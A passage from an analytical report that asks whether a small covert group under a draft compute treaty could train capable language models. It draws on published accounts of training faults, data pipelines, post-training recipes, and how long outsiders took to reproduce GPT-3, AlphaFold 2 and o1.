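A loss curve shows that a model is improving, but an engineer needs a comparison to judge whether it is improving fast enough. Hugging Face's small tests could not provide one because the 3-billion-parameter test models had also used the faulty split, so each test compared one slightly damaged model with another. The better design still performed better, so the results made sense and nobody had a reason to suspect the underlying software. SmolLM2 was a good comparison because the team had trained it with a similar recipe but without the split.

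Finding the fault therefore took a reference model, the habit of checking against it early, and a record of tests thorough enough to leave one main possible cause. A newcomer would start with none of these but could get most of them from outside. Hugging Face advises teams that compare themselves with an open model to ask its developers for intermediate checkpoints, and anyone who reads the playbook now knows to check the random seeds.

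The damage was also limited. Hugging Face judged that, without the correction, SmolLM3 would probably have performed about as well as SmolLM2 despite using nearly twice the computing for training. On 384 chips, the restart set training back about two days. A group with 16 chips would need 51 days to process the same trillion tokens, and 24 days to run tests that occupied Hugging Face's cluster for one day. If the group never noticed the fault, it would still get a working model after 19 months of training, but a weaker one than its hardware allowed. It could have trained an equally good model with roughly half the computing.

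### A summation error in the GPT-4.5 run

Even experienced engineers can misidentify the cause of a fault. In a recorded talk in 2025, OpenAI staff described a fault in the training of GPT-4.5, then the company's largest model. Glenn Lockwood, who keeps public notes on large computing systems, quotes them as saying that a crash occurred once every hundred or thousand steps and was "very easy to dismiss". The team also had other unexplained bugs with apparently unrelated symptoms, and voted on the likely cause.

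Correcting one error fixed all the supposedly separate bugs in OpenAI's training of GPT-4.5. The error was in torch.sum, a function that adds up numbers in PyTorch, a free software library that many AI developers use. This cause "got the least votes", according to the quotations in Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, and Timewell's account of the talk adds that the team had first suspected its own, more complicated code. OpenAI mostly ran that specialised code and used PyTorch's functions only for minor operations, so it ran code in the library that few other users would ever reach. Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5* describes the effects as silent correctness failures, meaning that the software sometimes produced wrong results without reporting an error.

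These are second-hand accounts of a talk, but they agree on the main point. Some of the most experienced training engineers in the world ranked the right answer last. They found it because someone read through the code and the team refused to tolerate a rare crash, both of which a newcomer can do. OpenAI also had tools that helped its engineers tell a hardware fault from a bug, and a newcomer would have to build or borrow something similar.

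### Sixteen chips and a three-hour silence

The closest published case to the treaty limit comes from Samsung SDS, a Korean technology company. *Operating Multi-Node Full Fine-Tuning on NVIDIA B300* (Kim, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) describes further training of an open-weight model with 33 billion parameters on exactly 16 B300 chips. The B300 is newer and faster than the H100, so this cluster had more computing power than the draft treaty would allow, but the problems of running it are much the same.

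One run went well for about five hours, then all 16 chips stopped making progress at step 3,850 of 3,857. No error message appeared for three hours. The usual activity reading stayed at 100% on most of the chips, because it shows only that a chip has been given a task. Power consumption was a better indicator of the fault, as it had dropped from around 1,000 watts per chip to about 190.

The team had divided its data so that each chip received the same number of records, but some records were longer than others. After the software packed the text into blocks of equal length, one chip had 30,835 blocks and another had 30,888, a difference of 0.17%. The chip with the fewest blocks finished early and waited for the others to join it in saving the model. The others were still training and waited for it to contribute to the next update, so the whole cluster stopped.

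Kim and colleagues estimated the loss at about 130 chip-hours, or about eight hours on 16 chips. The hang accounted for 48 chip-hours and the training since the last save for 85. They then added checks that take 2.7 seconds before each launch, and changed the program so that every chip stops at the same step. A failure that halts a run is annoying but loses little work if someone saves checkpoints regularly. The SmolLM3 seed error was far more dangerous because the run continued.

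The Samsung case also shows that a team can test on a small scale, as recommended, see everything work, and still launch a faulty run. A trial of a few hundred steps could not have revealed the problem, because every chip still has data at that point. Hugging Face's slow data loader likewise caused trouble only when engineers entered the full number of steps.

### New chips and unfinished software

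The team training Trinity Large, the 400-billion-parameter model introduced earlier, had the more mundane problem of finding software that worked well on its chips. According to *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026), the team used 2,048 B300s when these chips were brand new. Early test versions of the next PyTorch release did not fully support the B300, and later ones ran more slowly on it. The team looked for a good version by binary search, which means testing one near the middle of the list, discarding the half that cannot contain the answer, and repeating. Searching a hundred versions this way takes only about seven tests. A later upgrade made training roughly 5% faster.

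Programmers learn binary search early, so this case offers little support for the know-how argument. The chips were a harder problem. Some failed intermittently, and the faults became rarer only with updates to the chips' built-in software. A secret program could hardly ask the manufacturer for help, but it could avoid much of this trouble by using older chips, whose early faults others have already found and corrected.

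### Failures that grow with the cluster

The best-known record of a troubled training run is for OPT-175B, which Meta built to match GPT-3 and trained on 992 chips in late 2021. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) reports at least 35 manual restarts because of hardware failures over two months, and estimates that there were more than 70 automatic restarts. The team also removed more than 100 servers from service. Meta published the engineers' 114-page logbook, and from its dates Lockwood calculates that the run made progress only 52% to 59% of the time.

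Hardware was only part of the trouble. The loss repeatedly diverged, meaning it shot up and the model stopped learning. Engineers went back to an earlier checkpoint and lowered the learning rate, which sets how far the parameters move at each step. They learned to choose restart points by watching other internal signals. They also switched to a different training algorithm, saw progress stall, and switched back. This looks very much like work that depends on skill learned through practice.

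Within about three years of the OPT run, Meta had replaced much of its engineers' manual work with automatic tools and more stable settings. It trained the largest version of Llama 3, with 405 billion parameters, on about 16,000 H100s. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 466 interruptions in 54 days, 419 of them unplanned. Confirmed or suspected hardware problems caused about 78% of the unplanned ones. The run still spent more than 90% of its time on useful training, because software handled all but three of the interruptions without significant manual work. The loss rarely spiked, and nobody had to step in to stop it diverging.

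Most of these interruptions happen because the cluster has so many parts. In ordinary training every chip has to work at the same time, so one failure stops the whole job, and a cluster with twice as many chips fails about twice as often. The table scales the published rates down on that assumption. It also includes BLOOM, an open model whose developers report one or two chip failures a week (*BLOOM*, 2022), and a more recent Meta run (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, 2026), for which the calculation assumes eight chips per server.

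| Run | Chips | Reported interruptions | Same rate on 1,000 chips | Same rate on 16 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-175B | 992 | About 105 hardware restarts in two months | One every 14 hours | One every 5 weeks |
| BLOOM | 384 | 1–2 chip failures a week | One every 1.3 to 2.7 days | One every 12 to 24 weeks |
| Llama 3 | 16,384 | 419 unplanned in 54 days | One every 2 days | One every 19 weeks |
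| Recent Meta run | About 32,000 | 2.3 per 1,000 servers a day | One every 3.5 days | One every 31 weeks |

Some clusters fail more often. *TrainMover* (2024) cites a Meta figure of one failure every 7.9 hours for jobs on 1,024 chips, which would mean one every three weeks on 16 chips. *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024), a survey, reports more than 40 interruptions in one two-week stretch of the OPT run. Even at the worst of these rates, a 16-chip cluster would run for weeks between failures.

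At the other extreme, Salpekar and colleagues expect a failure every 18 minutes on 100,000 chips. Restarting takes up to ten minutes, so ordinary training would make progress only 44% of the time. They redesigned the process so that most of the cluster keeps working while one section recovers, which raised the figure to 80%. This engineering is valuable and difficult, but a small secret program has no use for it. Much of what a leading company knows about training concerns problems that only appear on clusters far larger than anyone could easily hide.

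Instability depends more on the model's size and design than on the number of chips. Hugging Face finds that small models with cautious settings rarely show sudden jumps in loss, and a group with 16 chips would be training small models. A larger group might run into instability if it tried an unfamiliar design. Early runs of Trinity Large were unstable in the component that decides which parameters handle each token. The team made several changes, including a new way of balancing the load, and the full run then had no sudden jumps in loss.

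### What remains on a small cluster

Of the four SmolLM3 faults, only the storage problem would probably disappear on 16 chips. Hugging Face's servers each had 28 terabytes of local drives, enough for the whole dataset, and a small group would not share its storage with other teams. The slow data loader would still be a problem, since the engineers reproduced it on one server. The seed error can occur with only two chips. Poor shuffling might do more harm on a small cluster. Sirovatka and colleagues, who had a similar problem with long documents, suspect it matters most when batches are small, as they often are on few chips. They noticed the problem partway through their run and changed the loader before the final phase.

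Errors in code can also mislead someone working alone. Thomas (2026), in *Why do OpenAI's GPT-2 weights beat mine?*, describes training models the size of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and comparing them with OpenAI's original. A bug in the scoring program had ranked Thomas's own models in the wrong order, although OpenAI's still came out ahead. Scoring bugs are a particular problem because a comparison of test scores exposed the SmolLM3 seed error. A group with a faulty scoring program could make the same comparison and miss a similar error.

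A damaged chip can also make arithmetic errors without any sign that something is wrong, which engineers call silent data corruption. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) notes that Meta attributed six of the Llama 3 interruptions to it and that Google estimated one such event every week or two while training its Gemini models. At the Llama 3 rate, a cluster of 16 chips would average one in about 25 years. This average is a little misleading because a few bad machines cause most of the trouble. Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions to seven servers out of roughly 4,000, and some of the investigations took days. At that rate, a group with 1,000 chips would have about a one in five chance of having such a server, and a group with 16 chips would have a chance well under 1%.

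Ordinary breakdowns are rare on a small cluster, but each one removes a larger share of its computing power. *LLM360 K2* (2025) describes a run on 480 chips that had hardware trouble almost every week, and the team kept four spare servers. A group with 16 chips has two servers, so if one dies and the group has no replacement, it loses half its computing power. This is a problem of supply and secrecy more than skill, because the group may find it risky to buy another server.

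Published counts probably understate the share of faults that come from software. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), on models with 2, 7 and 40 billion parameters, explains that hardware caused the most common interruptions because the team had already dealt with software bugs in preliminary tests. Its example of a hardware issue is a timeout alarm from the software that connects the chips, though the same kind of alarm finally revealed the hang at Samsung SDS, where the hardware was fine. Whatever the true share, the faults that a small group would still face are mostly errors in code and data, which are also the faults that can go unnoticed while a run continues.

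### What a published account can pass on

Every case so far comes from a published source, which is a difficulty for premise 1, because anyone can now read what a few engineers learned through hard experience. Meta AI released the OPT logbook hoping that its notes would "benefit newcomers into the field". Later teams evidently know of it, since Kim and colleagues and the Salamandra report both cite it. Argonne National Laboratory (2026), an American government research centre, now teaches such lessons in a course. Its slides describe a test that engineers run after every update to shared software. They train for 50 steps and check that the loss, the size of the parameter changes called for and the peak memory use all match the previous version exactly. If anything differs, they search for the change responsible.

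A newcomer who downloads a training program with the seed error already fixed doesn't even need to know about the error. As Hugging Face points out, a team that starts with a proven design inherits the knowledge of everyone who worked on it. Many of Hugging Face's own problems began where it departed from what it had used for SmolLM2. A secret program that copied an established recipe on familiar chips would avoid a large share of the faults in these accounts.

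However, a team can read about a fault and still fail to recognise it in its own run. PyTorch's documentation had for years carried a warning that a run will hang or fail if one chip receives less data than the others. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this, but they still lost 130 chip-hours to the fault. They also could not use the published remedies as they stood. One did not work with their method of splitting the model, and another had no effect on data packed the way theirs was. They had to understand why the remedies worked and build their own version.

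Written advice can also be wrong for a particular case. A common rule is to save memory by discarding intermediate results and recalculating them when needed. Kim and colleagues had memory to spare, and found that following the rule cut their throughput from 53,000 tokens per second to 33,000. Sirovatka and colleagues adopted a research paper's rule for splitting up numbers, then discovered that applying it to a single document containing a long string of digits could take minutes. Both teams found these problems by measuring. A newcomer can do that too, but only after thinking to question the rule.

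A sense of what is normal may be the hardest thing to write down. OpenAI's engineers said that a run that looked bad turned out to be fine about half the time, and one compared interpreting the signals to "reading tea leaves". Someone new to the work will stop healthy runs and let damaged ones continue. On 16 chips, one such mistake can waste a month or more. AI agents that read the logs might help if they can judge what is normal better than a newcomer can.

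Published accounts also include only the faults that someone found. If Hugging Face had not compared SmolLM3 with its predecessor, it might have released a mediocre model and a clean loss curve, and no reader would have known that anything was wrong. Experienced teams presumably miss some errors of this kind, and inexperienced teams probably miss more. The seed error would have wasted about half of the run's computing. Several undetected errors together could waste much more, but these accounts are not enough to estimate how many a typical newcomer would miss.

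## Building the training data and the post-training stage

Badly chosen training text doesn't cause an error message either, but the model turns out worse than it could have been. Hugging Face considers the choice and cleaning of data "by far the most influential aspect" of training a language model. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) write in *The FineWeb Datasets* that developers often treat their methods for this as closely guarded trade secrets. Data is therefore one of the areas where premise 1, the claim that a capable model requires unpublished know-how, is most likely to be true.

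### From web pages to training text

Most training text comes from Common Crawl, a public archive that has saved web pages since 2007. A data pipeline is the series of programs that turns these pages into tokens. A program must first extract the readable text from each page, leaving out menus and advertisements. *OLMo* (2024), a paper on a model from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, lists six steps that follow: selecting pages by language, filtering for quality, filtering out unwanted content, removing duplicates, mixing in other sources, and cutting the text into tokens.

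The institute's Olmo 3 models, which have up to 32 billion parameters, show how much text these steps remove. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) began with 252.6 billion web documents. Simple rules against spam, adult sites, repetition and non-English text removed about 85% of them, and removing duplicates cut the remaining 38.7 billion to 9.7 billion. The team then used small classifiers to sort the documents by topic and score their quality, repeated the best pages up to seven times and dropped the worst. Of the final 5.9 trillion tokens, 76% came from web pages, 14% from academic documents and 7% from computer code.

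To choose these proportions, the team trained many tiny models of 30 million parameters, each on a different mixture of texts, and used their scores to predict how any other mixture would perform. It then used a program to search for the mixture with the best predicted result.

Developers also change the mixture towards the end of training. For SmolLM3, Hugging Face began with 85% web text, 12% code and 3% mathematics, and finished with 63%, 24% and 13%. Many teams then add a stage called mid-training, which *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes as further training on a smaller, better set of texts while the learning rate falls. Ettinger and colleagues save small but valuable sources for this stage, because those sources would have little effect among trillions of other tokens.

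### Choices that intuition gets wrong

Someone has to decide what counts as a good page, how strictly to filter, and how much of each source to use. Common sense is a poor guide to all three. For example, Hugging Face warns that training on scientific papers from arXiv, a large public archive, can make a small model worse.

In *DataComp-LM*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) tested a similar idea by changing the data and keeping the rest of the training recipe fixed. They replaced a third of the web text with Wikipedia, books, code, arXiv papers and answers from a question-and-answer site. This helped when the web text was poorly filtered, but when it was well filtered, the average score fell from 31.1 to 29.9, on a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect. The experiment used models of 1.4 billion parameters and didn't test arXiv separately, so it supports the warning only indirectly. Academic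 text isn't always harmful, given how much of it went into Olmo 3. Its value depends on the size of the model and the quality of the rest of the training data.

Li and colleagues also compared ways to train a classifier to recognize good text. A classifier trained on Wikipedia led to a score of 35.7. One trained on sample instructions with answers, together with popular posts from a Reddit forum where people explain things simply, led to a score of 41.0. Human ratings of quality were of little use for choosing text.

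Removing duplicates too thoroughly can also make the data worse. Penedo and colleagues removed duplicates across all 96 of their snapshots of the web, expecting that more thorough removal would give them better data, but the resulting models barely improved. In a snapshot from 2013, they found that the 10% of text they had kept was worse than the 90% they had removed, with more advertisements and lists of keywords. They got better results by removing duplicates only within each snapshot.

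Researchers sometimes can't explain their own results. *OLMoE* (2024), about another of the institute's models, reports no consistent gain from adding Reddit posts and a collection of practice tasks called FLAN, and its authors had no "strong intuition" why. The Olmo 3 team later found a use for both sources in mid-training, after having a language model rewrite Reddit discussions as multiple-choice questions. *OLMoE* also explains that the loss can't show whether a source helps, because a lower loss may only mean that the text is easier to predict.

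A newcomer who relied on common sense would probably make several of these mistakes. The experts made them too, and found the right answers by running tests rather than through a trained eye for good text. The results, classifiers and filtered text are now published, so very little of this knowledge is tacit.

### How much better data helps

The table lists comparisons in which researchers kept the amount of training the same and changed the data. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, on which guessing scores 25%. ARC is a set of school science questions.

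| What changed | Training | Effect on scores |
|---|---|---|
| Details of the quality filter (Li and colleagues) | 7 billion parameters, 280 billion tokens | MMLU ranged from 35% to 44% |
| Keeping only educational pages (Penedo and colleagues) | 1.7 billion parameters, 350 billion tokens | MMLU rose from 33% to 37%, ARC from 46% to 57% |
| First and fifth versions of the mid-training mixture (Ettinger and colleagues) | 100 billion tokens of mid-training | Mathematics rose from 47.4 to 57.1, code from 23.4 to 27.7 |
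| Mid-training without mathematics, code or worked reasoning, compared with the final mixture (Ettinger and colleagues) | 100 billion tokens of mid-training | Mathematics was 27.5 without them and 57.3 with them |

The second comparison shows a skill that anyone can now copy. Penedo and colleagues had Llama 3 rate the educational value of 460,000 web pages from 0 to 5. Their prompt focused on school-level knowledge so that the ratings wouldn't favour highly technical pages. They then trained a much smaller model to imitate the ratings, used it to score all 15 trillion tokens, and kept 1.3 trillion. The scoring took 6,000 H100 hours, or about 16 days on 16 chips. A group that downloads the finished dataset can skip this work.

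The last comparison shows how much a small amount of text can matter. Mid-training made up less than 2% of the tokens in Olmo 3's smaller, 7-billion-parameter model, yet the model's mathematics score rose from 23.5 to 59.8 during that stage. A group that put all its effort into pretraining would waste much of its hardware. But all these scores come from tests with definite answers, so they are weaker evidence of whether a model is useful for long or open-ended work.

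### What data tests cost on a small cluster

A group that wants to improve on the public datasets has to run its own tests. Penedo and colleagues trained more than 70 models, which took about 80,000 H100 hours. That would occupy 16 chips for almost seven months, or 1,000 chips for a little over three days.

Small tests are often good enough for comparing ways of preparing data. Li and colleagues ranked ten methods using models of several sizes and compared the results with those for a 7-billion-parameter model. The correlation was 0.84 for models with about 400 million parameters and 0.96 for models with 1.4 billion. One test at the smaller size takes 26 hours of H100 time, so 16 chips could finish it in under two hours. A test at the larger size would take them 15 hours. Data preparation is unusually favourable to a small group in this respect, because many other design choices are harder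 to judge from small runs.

Mid-training takes more computing to study because the tests start from a large model that is already mostly trained. Ettinger and colleagues used 80 short runs to choose five of 25 sources of mathematics. A typical run used 10 billion tokens, half from the new source and half from the web. At the speed they report for their 7-billion-parameter model, 16 chips would need almost a day for one such run and about two and a half months for all 80. They also ran five tests of full mixtures of 100 billion tokens, each of which would take the same chips more than nine days. A group at the treaty's limit could follow the published mixture but could hardly develop its own.

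### Teaching a model to answer and reason

Post-training uses its own kinds of data. The reasoning version of Olmo 3 went through three stages of post-training, and Ettinger and colleagues published the data and code for each.

In the first stage, the model learns to imitate example answers. The team collected about 2.25 million examples, mostly by taking questions from public datasets and having open-weight models write out their reasoning. It discarded incomplete and repetitive answers, as well as incorrect ones where a program could check them. After this stage, the 32-billion-parameter model scored 66.2% on the 2025 AIME mathematics competition, compared with 36.7% for SmolLM3.

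The second stage trains the model to prefer the better of two answers. The team had found that training Olmo 3 to imitate more of a strong model's answers made it worse. Pairing the same kind of answers with those of a much weaker model made it better, and its AIME score rose to 70.7%. Few newcomers would guess that bad answers could help this much, but Hugging Face had already published a similar method for SmolLM3.

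The third stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times and training makes the successful attempts more likely. This requires environments, each consisting of a task, a setting in which the model can work on it, and a way to score the result. For mathematics, Olmo 3's scoring program compares the final answer with the correct one. For code, it runs the model's program against a set of tests. For instructions such as a word limit, it checks each condition, and for ordinary conversation another language model gives a score between 0 and 1. The team also removed problems that the smaller model could already solve most of the time, since it would learn little from them.

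Reinforcement learning raised the AIME score to 72.5%, and a further three weeks on 224 chips raised it to 78.1%. The same three weeks of work would take almost ten months on 16 chips. Most of the work is generating the model's attempts, which averaged more than 10,000 tokens each. Twenty of the team's 28 servers did nothing else, and the other eight still spent three quarters of their time waiting for attempts to finish. The 7-billion-parameter model's first run took about 15 days, but a repeat with improved software, which is also public, took six.

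The Olmo 3 team still relied heavily on trial and error, running each stage several times to find good settings, because, it explains, the theory of post-training is less developed than that of pretraining. For the imitation stage, it tried four learning rates, each on 256 chips for 36 hours. A group with 16 chips would need 96 days to repeat all four trials, or 24 days to train once with the best published setting. Using the published setting works best if the group starts from the same model, because the right settings vary between models.

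Distillation from a stronger model can replace part of this work. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI, estimates that distillation might cut the computing needed several-fold. Epoch AI expects that developers who use it will probably still need their own environments and reinforcement learning to get models that reason well across many kinds of task.

### Tests that show whether it worked

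Developers judge all of these choices by test scores, so a misleading test can lead to a series of bad decisions. Ettinger and colleagues added conversations to the mid-training data, including special markers for the start and end of each speaker's turn. The model's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 49 to 0 because the model had started putting the markers in its answers, and the scoring program could no longer read those answers properly. A developer who trusted the score would have thrown away useful data, when leaving out the markers was enough to fix the problem.

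Another danger is that the training data may contain the test questions. The Olmo 3 team found entire test sets in public datasets it had planned to use, and its first program for removing them missed some. Leaked questions raised scores on several tests but not on others, and on GSM8K the model did slightly better after the team removed them.

Testing also takes computing power. The Olmo 3 team spent between 10% and 20% of its computing on evaluation while developing the post-training recipe. The team used small models for many early decisions, but these score no better than chance on hard exams. It therefore measured how much probability a small model gave to the correct answer, which rises long before the model can produce that answer.

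Anyone can download these tests and the programs that run them, so a newcomer doesn't have to rediscover most of this. The process still has one informal step, which the team calls "vibe tests". Before choosing a final version, the team asked each candidate a series of questions and read the answers. Knowing what to ask and which answers should cause concern is closer to tacit knowledge than anything in the data pipeline.

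### One researcher and one machine

*From Base to Reasoning Model*, a post by Siri on the website of the AI company Pluralis, provides the most direct evidence about small teams. A single researcher trained a small model using mid-training, example answers, preference pairs and reinforcement learning in "a matter of weeks", on a machine with eight A100s, an older Nvidia chip. Together, the eight chips have about the same peak speed as two and a half H100s, far below the draft treaty's limit of 16.

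Siri started with the 1-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2, one of Meta's open-weight models, although the post's introduction mentions the 3-billion version. Siri used the data Hugging Face had published for SmolLM3 in the first three stages, and a public set of about 200,000 mathematics problems in the last. The model solved 2% of GSM8K problems at the start and 34% after mid-training. That share hardly changed over the next two stages, then reached 72% after reinforcement learning. The model also improved on a test of following instructions, where it overtook Meta's own post-trained version.

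Results in science were much weaker. On GPQA, a set of very difficult questions with four options each, the score went from 23% to 27%, about the same as guessing. The model may have been too small to know the answers. Reinforcement learning had rewarded only mathematics, and Siri found no reliable benefit elsewhere.

Limited hardware also forced Siri to leave long examples out of the preference stage, which needs a second copy of the model in memory. In reasoning mode, the GPQA score dropped from 27% to 21% at that stage. Reinforcement learning took longer than the other three stages combined. The choice of algorithm made little difference, although it sounds like a matter for experts. Two of the three that Siri tried gave almost the same results, and the third was somewhat behind.

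The result is good evidence that one person can repeat a published recipe on modest hardware. Pluralis has a commercial interest in showing that outsiders can train useful models, but the claim is plausible because the recipe and data were public and the hardware could handle the computing. The result is much weaker evidence that a newcomer could build something new. Siri was already a researcher in the field, Meta had done the pretraining, and Hugging Face had chosen the data and the order of the stages. A larger model would also have to be split across many chips, which brings back the kind of software fault that spoiled SmolLM3's first trillion tokens.

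Developing a recipe takes far more people than repeating one. *Olmo 3* lists 30 core contributors and more than 30 other authors. Hugging Face thinks two or three people could pretrain a model like Llama 3, but says a team needs a few more for post-training and other specialised work.

### Which data skills are public, for sale or private

For a model of roughly Olmo 3's ability, premise 1 is false as far as data is concerned. A group can download the cleaned text, the mid-training mixture, the example answers, the reinforcement learning problems and the code that uses them. The final Olmo 3 model scored higher on the 2025 AIME than Qwen 3, a leading open-weight model of the same size whose training data is not public, but lower on general knowledge and some reasoning tests. Like public model parameters, the data and code would remain available under a treaty.

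A small program can buy some of what it lacks. The developers of Trinity Large used training data from an outside company, and leading laboratories pay specialist firms to recruit doctors, lawyers and programmers who write example answers, or to build task environments. Environments for long tasks are the most valuable purchase, because public environments mostly consist of one question with one answer to check. Training a model to maintain a large program or work through a company's accounts requires a working copy of the software, realistic tasks, and a scoring method that the model can't cheat, all of which someone has to build and keep repairing.

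Such purchases would be risky for a secret program. A supplier that received an order for hundreds of environments would learn what sort of model the customer was training, and so would the experts who write the tasks. Buying answers from a leading company's model can also attract attention. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic has publicly accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on the outputs of its Claude models. A state could avoid outside suppliers by hiring its own experts, but a group of five people could not easily replace those suppliers.

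Laboratories' remaining secrets are mostly trade secrets: the exact data mixtures behind the strongest models, private tests that no training set contains, and large collections of environments. Li and colleagues point out that even companies that release a model's parameters now reveal very little about its training data. Lacking this material would delay a group that wanted to match the best models at long, practical tasks, since it would have to build much of it by hand or have AI systems build it. A leak could remove most of that delay, but it would not supply the staff's experience of deciding which sources, tasks and tests are worth trying next.

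## How long outsiders took to reproduce leading models

Public datasets and published recipes have saved newcomers much work, but the strongest developers still keep some of their know-how private. Premise 2 of the know-how argument is that outsiders cannot acquire this private know-how quickly. Several developers with different amounts of money and experience have tried to match a leading model without its makers' help, and their projects show how long this took.

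The attempts to reproduce GPT-3 are the best documented. In Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, Ben Cottier traced how similar models spread, though his cost estimates have wide ranges. Epoch AI has described how others followed AlphaFold 2, a DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, and o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. The most recent case is Trinity Large, which the American start-up Arcee built to compete with GLM-4.5, a Chinese open-weight model from July 2025. Each delay in the table runs from the release or announcement of the model that the project tried to match.

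| Project | Delay | Core team | Computing or cost | Earlier experience | Outside help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (the original) | – | 25 | $49 million for all computing | Smaller GPT models | – |
| Gopher, better than GPT-3 | 7 months | – | – | Had already begun scaling up language models | None known |
| GPT-NeoX-20B, an attempt to match GPT-3 | Fell short after 21 months | Mostly 2 | 9.3 × 10²² FLOP | Smaller models | Free chips, Nvidia's training code |
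| OPT-175B, a copy of GPT-3 | 23 months | 11 | $6 million for all computing | A large company's AI laboratory | Nvidia's training code |
| RoseTTAFold, close to AlphaFold 2 | 7 months | A small academic team | 64 V100 chips for four weeks | Research on protein structure | An outline of AlphaFold 2's design |
| DeepSeek-R1, similar to o1 | Just over 4 months | – | 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP | Several large models | – |
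| Trinity Large, aimed at GLM-4.5 | 6 months | 13 full-time, in a company of 30 | $20 million for everything | Post-training and one small model | Clusters and engineers from one company, data from another |

### The two years after GPT-3

OpenAI published GPT-3 in May 2020. Seven months later DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, but didn't publish the result until December 2021. Meta was the first developer to set out to copy GPT-3 and succeed. Its model, OPT-175B, came out 23 months after GPT-3.

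The 23 months between the GPT-3 paper and the publication of Meta's copy are a poor measure of the difficulty, because Meta wasn't working on the copy for most of them. Cottier estimates that the project took 78 days, including 33 days of training, and that publication came another four months later. Meta therefore started about 17 months after the GPT-3 paper. Cottier also estimates that OpenAI spent $49 million on computing (range $15 million to $130 million), including tests and failed attempts, while Meta spent $6 million (range $4 million to $10 million). Much of the saving came from newer chips.

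DeepMind and Google already had the engineers, data and computing to build a model like GPT-3 in 2020. According to Rethink Priorities, they hadn't done so because they hadn't yet seen how useful a much larger language model would be. DeepMind had started to scale up its models before GPT-3 appeared and surpassed GPT-3 quickly. Google had paid less attention and took about 18 months. These delays reflect how soon each company became interested and are almost no evidence of how skilled it was.

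EleutherAI, a collective of independent researchers, wanted to match GPT-3 but didn't. Two people did most of the work on its largest model, GPT-NeoX-20B. CoreWeave, a young cloud company that wanted to test its hardware, lent them the chips for free. The model had 20 billion parameters, compared with GPT-3's 175 billion, and took a little under a third as much computing to train.

Cottier doesn't attribute EleutherAI's failure to match GPT-3 to a lack of know-how. In March 2022 DeepMind published new rules for balancing a model's size against the amount of text it is trained on. By these rules, a model with about 15 billion parameters could match GPT-3 with a third of the computing if it was trained on four times as much text. EleutherAI had already trained a larger model, so Cottier concluded that it could now match GPT-3 if it collected enough text, which he thought was a much smaller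 obstacle than computing or engineering. The run he describes, of about 1.05 × 10²³ FLOP, would take 16 H100s a little over six months at 40% utilization.

Cottier ranks access to computing as the main obstacle for all the developers he studied, and expertise as the second. He estimates that an average project spent 16 times as much on computing as on salaries, but adds that salaries understate how hard it is to find skilled people. Ideas were a smaller obstacle, since most of the important ones were soon published. OpenAI didn't release the software it had used to train GPT-3, but in April 2021 Nvidia described its own method for splitting a model among thousands of chips and published the code. Meta and EleutherAI both built on it.

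By September 2022 Cottier had found 13 models similar to GPT-3. He was 85% confident that every publicly known one came from an AI company with more than $10 million or from a partnership with such a company. No university or independent group had built one alone. This is consistent with premise 2, but a shortage of money would explain it equally well, because those groups couldn't have paid for the computing even if they had known exactly how to build one.

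His estimate of the experience required is more useful for judging a small secret program. He thinks the core team needed at least two years of collective experience with models of a billion parameters or more, including practice at finding faults. Four people could gain that in six months if they had chips to practise on. The threshold is a judgement from a few cases, but it is far below the five to ten years that weapons designers thought a newcomer needed.

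### AlphaFold 2 and the first reasoning model

AlphaFold 2 is a cleaner test of premise 2, because computing power was hardly an obstacle. DeepMind's system won a protein-prediction contest in late 2020, and for months outsiders knew only the broad outline of its design. A small academic team used that outline to build its own system, RoseTTAFold, and published it in July 2021, on the same day DeepMind published the full details. Epoch AI estimates that RoseTTAFold took 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOP to train, about half as much as AlphaFold 2. Sixteen H100s could train RoseTTAFold in under three days.

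On the contest's proteins, RoseTTAFold scored about 80% for accuracy and AlphaFold 2 about 90%. The academics had come that close after seven months of work from an outline. AlphaFold 2's longer training may explain some of the gap, but Epoch AI suspects that its design was also more efficient. Nobody knows how long outsiders would have needed to close the gap unaided, because DeepMind then explained its method in a paper. The academics were also specialists in protein structure, so their result is weak evidence of what beginners could do.

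DeepMind announced AlphaFold 3 in May 2024 with a detailed paper but without its code. Before the end of the year, several groups, including one at MIT, had released open systems that came close to matching it.

Reasoning models are a closer parallel to what a secret program would probably aim to build. OpenAI released a preview of o1 on 12 September 2024 but did not publish its training method. By the end of January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek had published R1, which rivalled o1 on standard tests. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about a tenth of o1's computing, although the figure for o1 is little more than a guess. Other developers also followed within months. Epoch AI reports a rumour that Anthropic needed only about two weeks to reproduce the basic method. Anthropic's finished reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did not come out until February 2025, more than five months after o1's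 preview.

All these companies had already trained large models. They were missing one idea, that reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers could teach a model to reason at length, and they learned from o1's success that it was worth looking for. MacKenzie and Spinardi described the same effect among nuclear programs. A team that still had to learn how to train large models couldn't have moved as fast.

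Similar test scores don't guarantee a similarly useful model. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) claims that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work. That is surely too strong, but it is a fair warning against treating a benchmark result as a complete reproduction.

Once R1 was public, further copies were much easier to make. DeepSeek used 800,000 worked answers, about 4 billion tokens, to train smaller models that other developers had released. The version with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6% on the AIME mathematics competition, against 79.8% for R1. By the usual rule of thumb, training it took less than 10²¹ FLOP, or about a day and a half on 16 H100s. The smallest version, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored only 28.9%. So the first followers took months, but once someone had published a strong model to learn from, others could train a slightly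 weaker one in days.

### Trinity Large and the help Arcee bought

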